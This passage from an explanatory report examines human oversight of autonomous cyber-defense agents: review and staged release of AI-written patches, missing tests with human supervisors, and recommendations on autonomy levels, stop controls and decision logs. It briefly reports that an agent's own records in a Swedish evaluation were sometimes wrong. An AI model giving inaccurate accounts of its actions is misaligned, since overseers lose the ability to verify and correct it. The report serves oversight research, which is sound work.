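| Staged release | Reveal failures on a small group of machines before everyone installs the patch | Incomplete fixes and failures that are rare or delayed | Before each wider release, unless software decides |
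| Rollback | Return to the previous version after a failure | Harm that has already happened | After someone notices the failure |

Independent tests should come first because they can reject bad patches before anyone reads them. Human review is still valuable after that, since reviewers in the AI Cyber Challenge study rejected 20 of 53 patches. At that rate, a maintainer would read about 1.6 patches for every acceptable one.

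How long this takes is less certain. Stenberg estimated hours to days for vulnerability reports, but reading a short patch with good test results could be much quicker. The experts in the study presumably also worked under less pressure than a volunteer with a long queue, who might miss more mistakes.

Staged release reduces the number of machines that a bad patch can harm, but a small first stage often misses rare failures. If a patch crashes one machine in 1,000, a release to 100 machines has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and a release to 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Waiting does not help with every defect, since the network fix that caused Microsoft's November outage was months old.

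A staged release is also unlikely to reveal that a patch left the vulnerability open, because ordinary use rarely triggers the flaw. Users in the later stages remain unprotected until they receive the patch. A short first stage makes sense when attackers are already exploiting the flaw, while a longer one is safer for a less urgent patch to an important system.

Rollback suits companies that run the software themselves, but it is less useful when a machine won't restart, as reportedly happened in the NSA outage. Rolling back a patch also restores the original vulnerability, so operators need another temporary protection, such as blocking access to the affected feature. Rollback is therefore a useful backup for human review but a poor replacement for it.

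### Tests with human operators

The methods for response agents have hardly been tested with the people who would supervise those agents. The table includes the closest evidence from people, but none of it comes from a person supervising a learned defender.

| Method | Where researchers tested it | What people did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing policies | Enlarged CAGE 2 simulator | Nothing |
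| Operational budgets | CAGE 4 simulator | Nothing |
| Explanation score | Labeled network traffic | Nothing |
| Supervisor's commands | CAGE 4 simulator | Nothing; a scripted rule replaced the supervisor |
| Playbook software | Six commercial products | 24 participants used the products |
| Human patch review | Patches that had passed automatic checks | Experts judged whether the patches were correct |

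The five people in the Swedish cyber-range evaluation chose the responses themselves, which is a different task from monitoring an agent that acts every 30 seconds and deciding when to overrule it. A supervisor could trust the agent too much after a quiet week, or interrupt it so often that it is of little use. Simulations without people cannot measure either problem.

### Recommendations on authority

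In 2023, Lohn and colleagues recommended that policymakers set thresholds for authorizing autonomous defenders. An agent would have to meet a standard of capability and trustworthiness that depended on the risk of the decisions it could make. They suggested levels of autonomy similar to those for self-driving cars, based on an action's complexity and the harm an error could cause. Each level could have its own testing requirements.

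The report's recommendations draw on interviews with 23 experts. The report notes that even human defenders rarely have full freedom to act, and it lists stopping a service and permanently wiping a user's computer as risky actions. It leaves open whether an emergency should give an agent more authority and whether some actions should always require a person.

CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security center, and CSET each published an edition of the report, so their agreement is not independent support. Their long-term vision is an agent that makes high-stakes decisions without prior approval, but only within authorized bounds and inside its own organization's network. People would act as "choreographers, examiners, coaches and auditors" and no longer assign detailed tasks. Most of the people consulted thought partial autonomy had to come first.

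Lohn and colleagues also point out that people can still handle some tasks in time, because copying large files takes a while and some attackers work slowly to avoid detection. They therefore recommend concentrating research on situations where autonomy would help most. This is sensible, because saving ten minutes during a month-long intrusion may not justify the risk of letting an agent act alone.

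The report doesn't say how reliable an agent must be before it may isolate a server or restore a database. At the time, companies were making those decisions themselves, and one government interviewee worried that trade secrets made it hard for outsiders to judge whether a system was trustworthy. The Australian government's 2025 guidance on SOAR is more recent, but it covers playbooks rather than learned policies.

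The report says operators must be able to redirect or stop the system, see accurate and current information about it, and review logs of its decisions and reasons. These requirements are hard to meet because a small neural network does not produce written reasons to log, and the agent's records in the Swedish evaluation were sometimes wrong. A useful log would also need confirmation from a separate monitoring system that the machine was actually isolated.
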